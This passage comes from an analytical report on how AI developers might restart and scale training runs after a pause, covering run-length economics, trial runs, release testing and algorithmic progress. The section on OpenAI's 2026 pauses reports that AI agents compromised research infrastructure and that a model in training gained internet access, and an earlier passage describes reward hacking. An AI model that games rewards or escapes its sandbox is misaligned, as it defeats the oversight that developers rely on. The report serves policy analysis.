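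Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the idea to AI. In their version, a developer wants the largest possible run by a fixed deadline T and has to choose a start date S. It trains throughout on the hardware it could buy on the start date. If the computing power available to it grows at a rate g, the compute of the run is proportional to

(T − S) × e^(gS).

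The first factor is the length of the run, which shrinks as the developer waits, and the second is the speed of the hardware, which grows. The derivative with respect to S is

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1],

and it equals zero when the length, T − S, is 1/g.

If a run of L days has a fixed end date, starting it a day later loses 1/L of its compute, and better hardware adds back g/365, where g is the yearly rate of hardware improvement. If hardware improves by 0.4 percent a day, a developer planning a 100-day run should start at once, because a day's delay would lose 1 percent of the compute. In a 400-day run the loss would be only 0.25 percent, so the developer should wait.

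The answer depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues worked through several cases.

| What improves | Growth rate g, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, doubling every 2.46 years | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| The same, plus algorithms improving 44x in seven years | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Total training compute (better chips and larger budgets), doubling every 6.3 months | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
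| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Budgets matter most in this table because they had been growing much faster than chips were improving. Sevilla and colleagues were least certain about the rate for algorithms. It came from research on image recognition, and they suspected that some kinds of progress had been faster.

In 2025, Epoch AI updated the calculation. It now estimated that algorithms improve 3x a year, meaning that a developer needs only a third as much compute each year for the same result, and that computing power per dollar grows 1.35x a year. The combined rate is

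g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40,

so the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This is close to the 9.1 months in the earlier table, but for a different reason. Epoch AI left growing budgets out because developers can add new chips to a run in progress. The new rate for algorithms, 1.10, happens to be almost the same as the old rate for budgets, 1.03.

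If run lengths keep growing 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes runs of two to nine months in its projections.

### Choosing a length after a pause

After a pause, the relevant growth rate, g, is that of the compute a run can actually use. If usable compute doubles every six months (4x a year), g is ln 2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.39, and the limit is about 8.7 months, or 263 days. At 2.5x a year, the limit is 13 months. If runs take a rising share of available compute, so that training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the limit is 7.5 months.

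The hypothetical developer's 100-day run is well below all these limits. The next table shows how long the developer would need, at the same run share and utilization, for a run of 1.5e28 FLOP, the size on the trend when the pause ends.

| Fleet | Trend-size run, started at once | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4x a year during and after the pause | 156 days | 263 days |
| Grows 2.5x a year during and after the pause | 400 days | 398 days |
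| Frozen during the pause, then grows 4x a year | 2,500 days | 263 days |

In the first row, the developer can reach the old trend by training for eight weeks longer than before. The trend would rise by another 28 percent in those eight weeks. In the second row, starting at once and waiting are about equally good. In the third row, the developer would do better to wait 19.5 months while its fleet grows, presumably training smaller models in the meantime, and then train for 8.7 months. That would take 28 months in total, compared with nearly seven years if it started at once.

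These limits aren't sharp. Suppose the fleet grows 4x a year and the developer has a fixed deadline. A 263-day run gets 1.4 times as much compute as a 100-day run that finishes on the same date. Any run between six months and a year long gets within about 6 percent of the maximum compute. A developer therefore loses little compute by choosing six months over nine, and starting later lets it adopt better algorithms.

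Waiting is more attractive when a developer is catching up quickly. Suppose a pause stops chip deliveries but the factories keep expanding, so the developer restarts with 1 million H100-equivalents and receives new ones at a rate of 5.7 million a year. At first g is 5.7, so 1/g is only 64 days. If the developer starts on the first day and trains for 160 days with the chips it has, the run is 1.6 times as large as its usual 100-day run. If it waits 60 days and then trains for 100, it finishes on the same day but trains on twice as many chips, so the run is 2.0 times as large as usual.

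New capacity often arrives in blocks, when a building opens, and then the choice is easier to calculate. If a new cluster will multiply the usable chips by k after w days, waiting gives the larger run whenever the deadline is more than

k × w ÷ (k − 1)

days away. With a cluster that doubles the chips in 60 days, the developer should wait if it can accept a result after day 120. If it needs a model sooner, it should start with what it has. The first large run after a pause could therefore begin months after the pause ends, even though the developer has both the permission and the chips for a smaller one.

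### What rivals do to the choice

The calculations so far assume a developer that wants the largest run by a given date. With a rival in the race, it may care more about being first. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on scientific computing, describes a race between two groups that need the same result. One starts immediately and needs τ years. The other waits t years for a faster computer and finishes after

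t + τ × e^(−t/2.17)

years, where 2.17 years is the time in which speed grows by a factor of e. If the job takes five years on today's computer, the second group does best to wait 1.8 years, and it finishes a year before the first. If the job takes less than 2.17 years, the first group wins. Since frontier training runs have lasted about three months, developers in a race for a fixed result should start at once unless their usable compute is growing extremely fast.

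Because AI developers don't need a fixed result, they can release a weaker model first and a stronger one later. Suppose two developers restart on the same day with equal fleets that grow 4x a year. The first trains for 100 days. The second trains for 30 days, then uses its chips for another run that lasts until day 100. That run gets 78 percent as much compute as the first developer's, because it is shorter but uses a slightly larger cluster. The second developer has a new model on day 30, 70 days before the first. Time for preparation and testing would reduce this advantage.

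If the second developer's strategy became common, progress at the end of a pause would look less abrupt. With the numbers used above, that developer's first run has a jump factor of 4.8 and its second has one of about 12.5. The strategy seems attractive because an early model would bring in revenue and could help with research. But a developer might still prefer the longer run if customers mostly want the strongest model available.

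Sevilla and colleagues addressed the objection that developers don't work toward fixed deadlines. They argued that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model released in any quarter will come from the run closest to the best length. Developers that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind. This argument is weaker right after a pause. If all developers have to start on the same day, whoever chooses the shortest run releases first, and the developer with the best run length doesn't lead in model size until months later.

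Uncertainty also favors short runs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors avoid tying up money in long projects when they don't know what will happen. A developer coming out of a pause has an additional reason to keep runs short, since the government might impose another pause before a long run finishes.

### How well the model fits real runs

In 2023, a group of students compared this model with data on 95 past training runs. Developers maximizing compute per dollar would have used recent chips, but the GPUs in the average run had come out about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the compute they got per dollar. Longer runs also got more compute per dollar than shorter ones, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. Some open-source researchers told the students that they rarely thought about delaying a run to wait for better hardware. The students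 were confident that the model doesn't describe how developers choose the length of a run. The data fit the model's limits on run length better. The longest run took six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the model.

Two systems on Epoch AI's list trained for longer than the 8.6-month limit. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, which also played games, trained for 272. No language model on the list trained for more than 180 days. The limit is therefore more useful as a ceiling than as a forecast. Developers of the largest models have recently stopped training after little more than a third of that time, probably because they would lose customers and attention by releasing late.

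Another problem is that chips improve in steps, with a new generation every one or two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept this but expect it to change the best run length by only a few months. The steps would matter less after a pause, because most of the growth in usable compute would come from having more chips.

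The model also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run. But a developer can use the chips for something else afterwards, so buying a large number shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the model implies. This makes shorter runs on more chips more attractive. Renting does too, since a developer could wait as long as possible and then rent a very large cluster for a few weeks. Sevilla and colleagues say their model doesn't apply to renters whose runs need only a small fraction of the available capacity, but a run on 5 million H100-equivalents would need far more than a small fraction.

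### Adding chips during a run

The most important assumption for a developer coming out of a pause is that the cluster stays the same size throughout the run, but a developer can load a checkpoint onto a larger cluster and continue training. The Olmo 3 team did this on a small scale, starting on 512 GPUs and moving to 1,024 after nine and a half days.

Adding chips during a run makes a large difference when they arrive quickly. In the example with 5.7 million new chips a year, a developer that adds no chips mid-run gets 2.0 times its usual compute by day 160 if it waits 60 days to start, and 1.6 times if it starts at once. If it starts at once and adds its usual share of the new chips as they arrive, it gets 3.9 times. It then has no reason to wait for chips, but it needs software that can add them during the run and batches large enough to keep them busy.

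Sevilla and colleagues found that if developers can add chips, growing budgets alone give them no reason to wait. The limit then depends only on how fast chips improve, and it returns to about 3.6 years. But a developer chooses most of its training method at the start, and a long run leaves it with an old one. In May 2026 they added a case that includes this. If chips, budgets and algorithms improve at rates h, b and a, and G = h + b, the best length L satisfies

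(1 + a/G) × hL + (ab/G²) × (e^(GL) − 1) = 1.

With the original growth rates, L is 10.2 months. With the 2025 estimates for chips and algorithms and the original estimate for budgets, it falls to about 6.6 months. Adding chips therefore removes the reason to wait for a larger cluster, but very long runs still aren't worthwhile when algorithms are improving this fast.

Changing a run midway also has drawbacks. New chips may have different amounts of memory or work best with different number formats, so a model designed for the old ones may run inefficiently on them. OpenAI kept changing the design of OpenAI Five during its ten months of training. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final design, and this version needed only 20 percent as much training to beat the original in 98 percent of games. OpenAI could not have started with that version, because it arrived at the final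 design through the long run. After a pause, a developer still adapting its methods to a much larger cluster might likewise do better to treat its first run as practice and start again.

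## Trial runs before the main run and testing before release

Even a developer with plenty of chips and power may not start its largest run on the day a pause ends, because it usually trains smaller models first to check that its methods will work at full size. After the run, it still has to finish the model, test it and decide who may use it.

### What developers learn from small runs

Developers follow pre-training mainly through the loss, a number that measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and a simple version is

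loss = E + A × C^(−b),

where C is the compute of the run and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A developer estimates E, A and b from small runs, then uses them to predict the loss of a large one.

Suppose runs of 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP end with losses of 2.10, 2.00 and 1.92. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, so each improvement is 0.8 times the previous one. If that continues, the loss levels off at 1.60, and a run of 1e28 FLOP should reach 1.73. But if the third loss had been 1.93, perhaps because of a slightly bad setting, the same calculation would predict 1.81 for the large run, which the original curve reaches at about 1e26 FLOP. An error of 0.01 in one small run therefore changes the prediction for 1e28 FLOP about as much as a hundredfold cut in compute would. At 1e25 FLOP, the two predictions differ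 by only 0.025.

Developers make the fit more reliable by using many more runs. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out the Chinchilla rule, and then one much larger model to test it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It found some of the model's abilities much harder to predict.

Small runs also help a developer choose settings, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. The best value often changes with the size of the model, so engineers find the best value at several small sizes and extend the pattern to estimate the best value for the full-size model. They compare model designs and mixtures of data in a similar way. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast that such experiments are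 essential before a long, costly pre-training run, according to the publication Transformer.

Other problems appear only at full size. The loss can jump in the middle of a run, and engineers then have to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip some data or change a setting. Google saw about 20 such jumps when it trained the largest version of PaLM, its 2022 language model, but none when it trained the smaller versions.

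Reinforcement learning needs its own trials because a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A stronger model can find tricks that a weaker one missed, so a scoring system that worked in a small trial may fail in the main run. These trials have become more important as reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training.

### Large steps and skipped steps

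A 25-fold step would have precedent. Each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than its predecessor, according to Transformer, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. But GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, and in between OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the system it had rebuilt for GPT-4. OpenAI says fixing the bugs it found made GPT-4's training unusually stable.

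The best-known disappointment is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A model can reach the loss its developer predicted and still do worse than a smaller model with better post-training, so this doesn't show that the step up in scale was too large or that the run went wrong. At the time, developers were also finding that reasoning training gave comparable gains for far less money.

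Grok 4, from xAI, is closer to the situation after a pause. It had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but it didn't do markedly better in evaluations than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the better methods other companies had found through experiments. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". A developer that gathers chips throughout a pause but can do few experiments might also end up with a very large model that is only about as good as smaller ones. But this is an outsider's explanation of one case, and xAI may have had other problems.

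The hypothetical developer can estimate whether a trial is worth the time. If its fleet grew 4x a year during the pause, a trend-size run takes 156 days on 3.2 million chips. A trial one tenth as large takes about 16 days on the same chips. If the trial reveals a fault that would have ruined the main run halfway through, it saves the developer 78 days. The developer should therefore skip the trial only if it thinks the chance of such a fault is below about 20 percent. The trial saves no time if the fault would show up in the first two weeks of the main run anyway.

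That trial would use 1.5e27 FLOP, or 2.5 times the largest run before the pause. If we count it as the first large run, the jump factor is only 2.5, even though a run ten times larger starts two weeks later. Such a small first step would add little safety unless the developer gave researchers time to study the trial model before starting the main run.

### How much learning survives a pause

Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Impacts that a run of 1e28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 1e27 a year earlier, though he didn't know how much better. The smaller run is close in size to the hypothetical developer's old record, and the larger is close to its trend-size run. He also noted that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or the best choice, only at larger scales.

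How much a developer can learn during the pause depends on the largest run it is still allowed to do. The table compares three rules. The last column shows how long the developer could use all 3.2 million chips on one run before reaching the limit.

| Largest run allowed during the pause | Compared with the trend-size run | Time on 3.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| The old record, 6e26 FLOP | 1/25 | 6 days |
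| The size of GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP | About 1/700 | 5 hours |
| No training at all | None | None |

Under either of the first two rules, researchers can keep fitting scaling laws, comparing methods and preparing data. They could also run short rehearsals with the full number of chips. A complete test on millions of chips would exceed the limit, but a few hours would be enough to measure communication delays and practice recovering from failures. A regulator might object because a rehearsal looks much like the start of a forbidden run. Researchers could not run any trials in a pause where all compute must serve outside customers.

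Small runs can't replace the experience of a long run at full size. Google would not have found the jumps in PaLM's loss by training more small models. The developer would still have the results of its old record run, but those apply to its old methods. After two years, much of its training method would be new, and nobody would have tested the new parts in runs above the limit. Engineers who had handled large runs might also have left.

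OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that small-scale research can continue at full speed while a company holds back its largest runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold for most of that month. But researchers also had more compute and were using coding agents far more. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the research organization.

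A pause that allows runs up to the old record would therefore preserve most of what developers learn from small experiments, but they would have to wait until after the pause to practice at sizes between the old record and the trend. One intermediate run would take only a couple of weeks if the fleet had grown 4x a year, but 250 days if it had been frozen. With a frozen fleet, the developer would have to scale up more slowly in any case.

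### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back large training runs several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how long a restart takes. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a software service that its training runs depended on. It soon restored the service with more restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run remained on hold.

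Before work could resume, engineers had to more strictly isolate programs written by AI models, cut riskier work off from the internet and extend the monitoring of models. They checked each kind of work separately, so some of it restarted much earlier than the rest. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements.

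On August 7, OpenAI added further restrictions because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs then had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test the safeguards before it restarted the largest run on August 28. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

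The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, before it could restart. The testers included teams of AI agents, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, the company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. It described the new protections on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

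The last column of the table shows how much a fleet would grow during each interruption at 4x a year.

| What OpenAI stopped | Length | What it needed before restarting | Fleet growth at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | 5 percent |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Up to 39 days, until August 28 | New safety and security requirements, plus evidence from smaller runs | 16 percent |
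| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming | 4 percent |

We can learn about restart delays from these interruptions, but almost nothing about overhang. The chips stayed in place with their power and network connections, and the fleet had little time to grow. Even if OpenAI had put every new chip into its next run, the effect would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary growth. The interruptions also applied to only part of its work. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

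Most of the freed chips also went to other work. In the week after the August 7 restrictions, the number of reinforcement learning GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in reinforcement learning, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. After a pause, a developer might likewise have to take chips back from research that had expanded to use them.

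OpenAI's restarts were probably easier than a restart after a two-year pause would be. Its engineers had been working on the same runs a few weeks earlier, and the code and data were still current. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready, since neither of its two conditions in September required outside approval. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but by October 22 the two groups had not verified the fixes. After a government pause, a regulator might require such checks before any large run.

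A developer that knew a pause was ending could do much of the security work in advance, but some of it requires running the model. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning, measured by GPUs, was done to test the new protections. IANS also reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, so a safety problem can end a training run as well as delay it.

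The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. Generating attempts took 80 percent of the compute in INTELLECT-2, so monitoring every attempt in a similar run would add 16 percent to the total, and the same chips could do about 14 percent less reinforcement learning. If the whole run were reinforcement learning, a jump factor of 16 would fall to about 14. Pre-training would lose much less, because the model takes no actions that need monitoring during that stage.

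### From the end of training to release

After pre-training, a developer still has to do post-training and test the model's abilities and safeguards. It may then give outside experts access before releasing the model to some or all customers. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI said it spent six months making the model safer and more reliable before releasing it in March 2023.

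Developers have since shortened the wait by testing models during training. For its o1 reasoning models, OpenAI gave outside testers several snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Testers had access to the first version from early August to mid-September 2024, and OpenAI released it on September 12. They received snapshots of the full model starting in October, about two months before its release in December.

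Astra took at least six weeks to go from internal experiments to release. OpenAI was already using Astra-class models in reinforcement learning on July 20, 2026, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as Axios reported. Those weeks included some training as well as testing, and OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards.

| Model | What the interval covers | Length |
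|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of initial training to release | About 7 months |
| o1-preview | Testing by outside experts | About 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Known use in internal experiments to release | At least 45 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | First sign of critical cyber capabilities to release | 27 days |

The intervals in the table suggest that a developer can now release a model within weeks of finishing it if the tests go well. They don't prove that testing has become shorter, because they aren't directly comparable. If the tests go badly, the wait can be much longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

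Some outside testing continues after release and so doesn't delay it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later tested the released product, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two security weaknesses that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session.

Other tests now take place during training. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organizations access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. He welcomed the agreements but argued that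 they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Because the evaluators will study models during training and internal use, Apollo's four months don't have to delay a release.

Developers can also release a model in stages. GPT-5.6 was at first available only to partners approved by the US government, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. With Astra, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to expand access later. The release date of such a model depends on whether we count access by the first customers or by the general public, and on which abilities they can use.

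### Waiting periods in law

No US law in force in November 2026 appears to require developers to wait a fixed time before training or releasing a frontier model. The closest thing is a voluntary arrangement under an executive order of June 2, 2026, which lets developers give the federal government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order does not require licenses or safety tests, or give the government a veto. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) still advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

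The total delay could be longer than 30 days because the government's review comes before a developer shares the model with trusted partners, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets access only after the partners do. The arrangement may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't check which models it covered.

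According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Congress has several proposals to require evaluations before release, but none has become law. State laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which compares the three laws, lists no waiting period in any of them. A government that had just ended a pause might well add one, since it would already have the power to stop large runs.

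### Internal use before release

A developer can use a model before its customers can. The developer's staff may begin with early snapshots while training continues, then use the model for everyday work while testers examine it. A review by outside partners or the government delays public release but doesn't have to delay internal use. Rules for internal use tend to be looser than rules for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU law, covers the company's released models but only some risks from internal use.

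Developers have started to apply more safeguards while models are still in development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach its High level of dangerous capability, and also during development for those that reach its Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the extra requirements delayed the work of OpenAI's own researchers. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

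Problems can also interrupt internal use after it begins. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI gave its staff limited access to an unreleased model, paused access when problems emerged, and restored it on a limited basis after improving the safeguards. OpenAI said internal use had revealed behavior its earlier tests had missed.

The date a model is ready for internal use matters more for the size of the next run than its release date. A finished model can help researchers write code, monitor experiments and find faults in training, so a developer can use its first model after a pause to prepare the second before releasing either. But over the six months before September 2026, agents at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, according to the company.

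Safety tests also use only a small part of a developer's chips, so the developer can start training a larger model on the rest, unless its own rules or a regulator require the tests to finish first. OpenAI applied such a rule in August, when it held back its largest run until smaller ones had provided more evidence about the model's behavior. If every developer did this after a pause, testing would slow the growth of training runs, but a developer could already be training a larger model by the time outsiders saw the one being tested if testing were required only before public release.

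## Capability gains that need no larger run

Chips, power and time limit how many operations a training run can perform, but they don't determine how capable the resulting model is. A developer could leave a pause with a frozen fleet and a jump factor of 1 and still train a much stronger model than its last one, if its researchers had found better methods during the pause. This is the most serious objection to predicting slow progress in capability from slow growth in run size. In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute and the amount of pre-training compute predicted a model's capabilities fairly well. It has predicted them less and less well since then, as developers have relied more on other methods.

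A developer that can't enlarge its training runs can look for better algorithms, give an existing model more post-training, or spend more compute on each answer. These gains add to a leap in capability after the pause only if the pause keeps developers from using them, because gains that customers already have during the pause won't be new when it ends.

### Better algorithms

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute, as in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 3x a year. A run's effective compute is its FLOP multiplied by the savings since some starting date. Ajeya Cotra used this measure in a 2020 forecast of advanced AI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

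*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the savings at about 3.5x a year by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. It describes this as consistent with a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

The last column of the table applies these rates to the hypothetical developer after a 24-month pause with a frozen fleet. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year and runs on the trend grow 5x, effective compute on the trend grows by a factor of 5a. A developer whose run size hasn't changed is then behind by

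lag in months = 24 × ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln a).

| Estimate | Saving per year | Saving over 24 months | Lag with a frozen fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8x | 3.3x | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8x | 8x | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 3x | 9x | 14 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5x | 12x | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3x | 28x | 12 months |

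Better algorithms therefore make up for between a quarter and half of the delay. To benefit from them, the developer still has to complete a training run, which takes about as long as before.

The table assumes that research continues at full speed, which may not be possible with a frozen fleet. In the model behind the 3.5x estimate, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. By the same relationship, progress would stop if compute stopped growing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organization Forethought, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a later stage, when AI systems do the research themselves. Its model holds compute constant and lets better software supply more research labor, which in turn improves the software.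 Forethought estimates a chance of about 60 percent that progress would then accelerate. It also estimates that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reached its limits.

The rules of the pause determine how much of this progress accumulates unused. If they only cap the size of runs, a developer can train at its old record of 6e26 FLOP with algorithms nine times as efficient and get a model that would have taken 5.4e27 FLOP with the old ones. Capability then keeps rising during the pause, at about 40 percent of the usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI points out that policymakers could respond to better algorithms by updating their thresholds. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they would have to lower the cap to 6.7e25 FLOP after two years to hold capability constant. The first run after the pause would then gain the whole factor of 9 on top of the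 jump factor.

### Do small-scale gains carry over?

Researchers can find an improvement during a pause and use it later only if they can recognize it in the runs they are still allowed to do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which earlier research had put at a factor of 22,000. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found that, together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the literature that other innovations reduced it by less than another factor of 10.

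Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute, from modest in small models to very large in frontier models. Many of the other innovations helped about equally at every size tested.

A factor of 100 over 11 years is about 1.5x a year. If researchers found only improvements that work equally well at all sizes, they would accumulate a factor of about 2.3 during a 24-month pause instead of 9, and a developer with a frozen fleet would be 19 months behind the trend. The estimate is rough because it relies on one team's experiments and on a period when researchers were working on smaller models.

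An improvement whose benefit grows with scale is harder to find during a pause. Suppose a new design saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 1e24 FLOP, and this factor grows by half with each tenfold increase in run size. The design saves a factor of 3.4 at the old record of 6e26 FLOP, and a factor of 6 at the trend size of 1.5e28. Researchers allowed to train up to the old record would notice the design and could predict most of its value. If the limit were 1e24 FLOP, they might discard it as a minor improvement and discover its value only after the pause, as their runs grew.

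Some people worry that researchers will find an algorithm so efficient that nobody needs large runs. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, one commenter wrote that the research community would "probably discover" a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Someone replying to a similar concern under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden, very large improvements at low compute have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The transformer is consistent with this reply, because most of its advantage appeared only in large runs.

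### More post-training for existing models

Post-training can improve a model a lot with little compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the company's first reasoning model at its high-effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1-high scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they scored 95 and 50 percent. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, though this isn't certain, and that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. If training compute grows 5x a year, it grows 10 percent in about three weeks. Epoch AI thinks the scores would have barely changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pre-training. But o1-high also uses more compute to produce each answer, so training accounts for only part of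 the gain.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved even more, from 10 to 71 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

A developer leaving a pause probably won't see gains this large again, because these models were among the first to get much reasoning training. Epoch AI found that compute for this training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew 4x to 5x a year. If reasoning training started with a tenth as much compute as pre-training, it would catch up within about four to seven months at those rates. It would then use half of training compute and could no longer grow much faster than the developer's total compute.

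Longer training still helps, at least for smaller models. An additional 21 days of reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's score by about 20 points on IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, but by only about 5 points on the AIME math test.

Post-training also needs chips and time. If it used a fifth as much compute as the hypothetical developer's record run, it would need 1.2e26 FLOP. With the developer's old 200,000 chips at 20 percent utilization, this would take about 35 days. With 3.2 million chips it would take two days if the work could be divided perfectly, but reinforcement learning has a minimum duration because a model has to finish its attempts before the developer can score them. If the longest attempt in each step is 30,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, a step takes at least 5 minutes, and 8,000 steps take about 28 days or more.

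Training on long tasks is slower still. If each attempt takes an hour, 8,000 steps in sequence take 333 days. A developer could overlap the steps and finish in perhaps 67 days by letting the model that generates the attempts fall up to five steps behind the version being trained. More chips would allow more attempts per step but would not make a single attempt faster. The first improved version of an old model could therefore appear within weeks of a pause ending, before any large new pre-training run finished.

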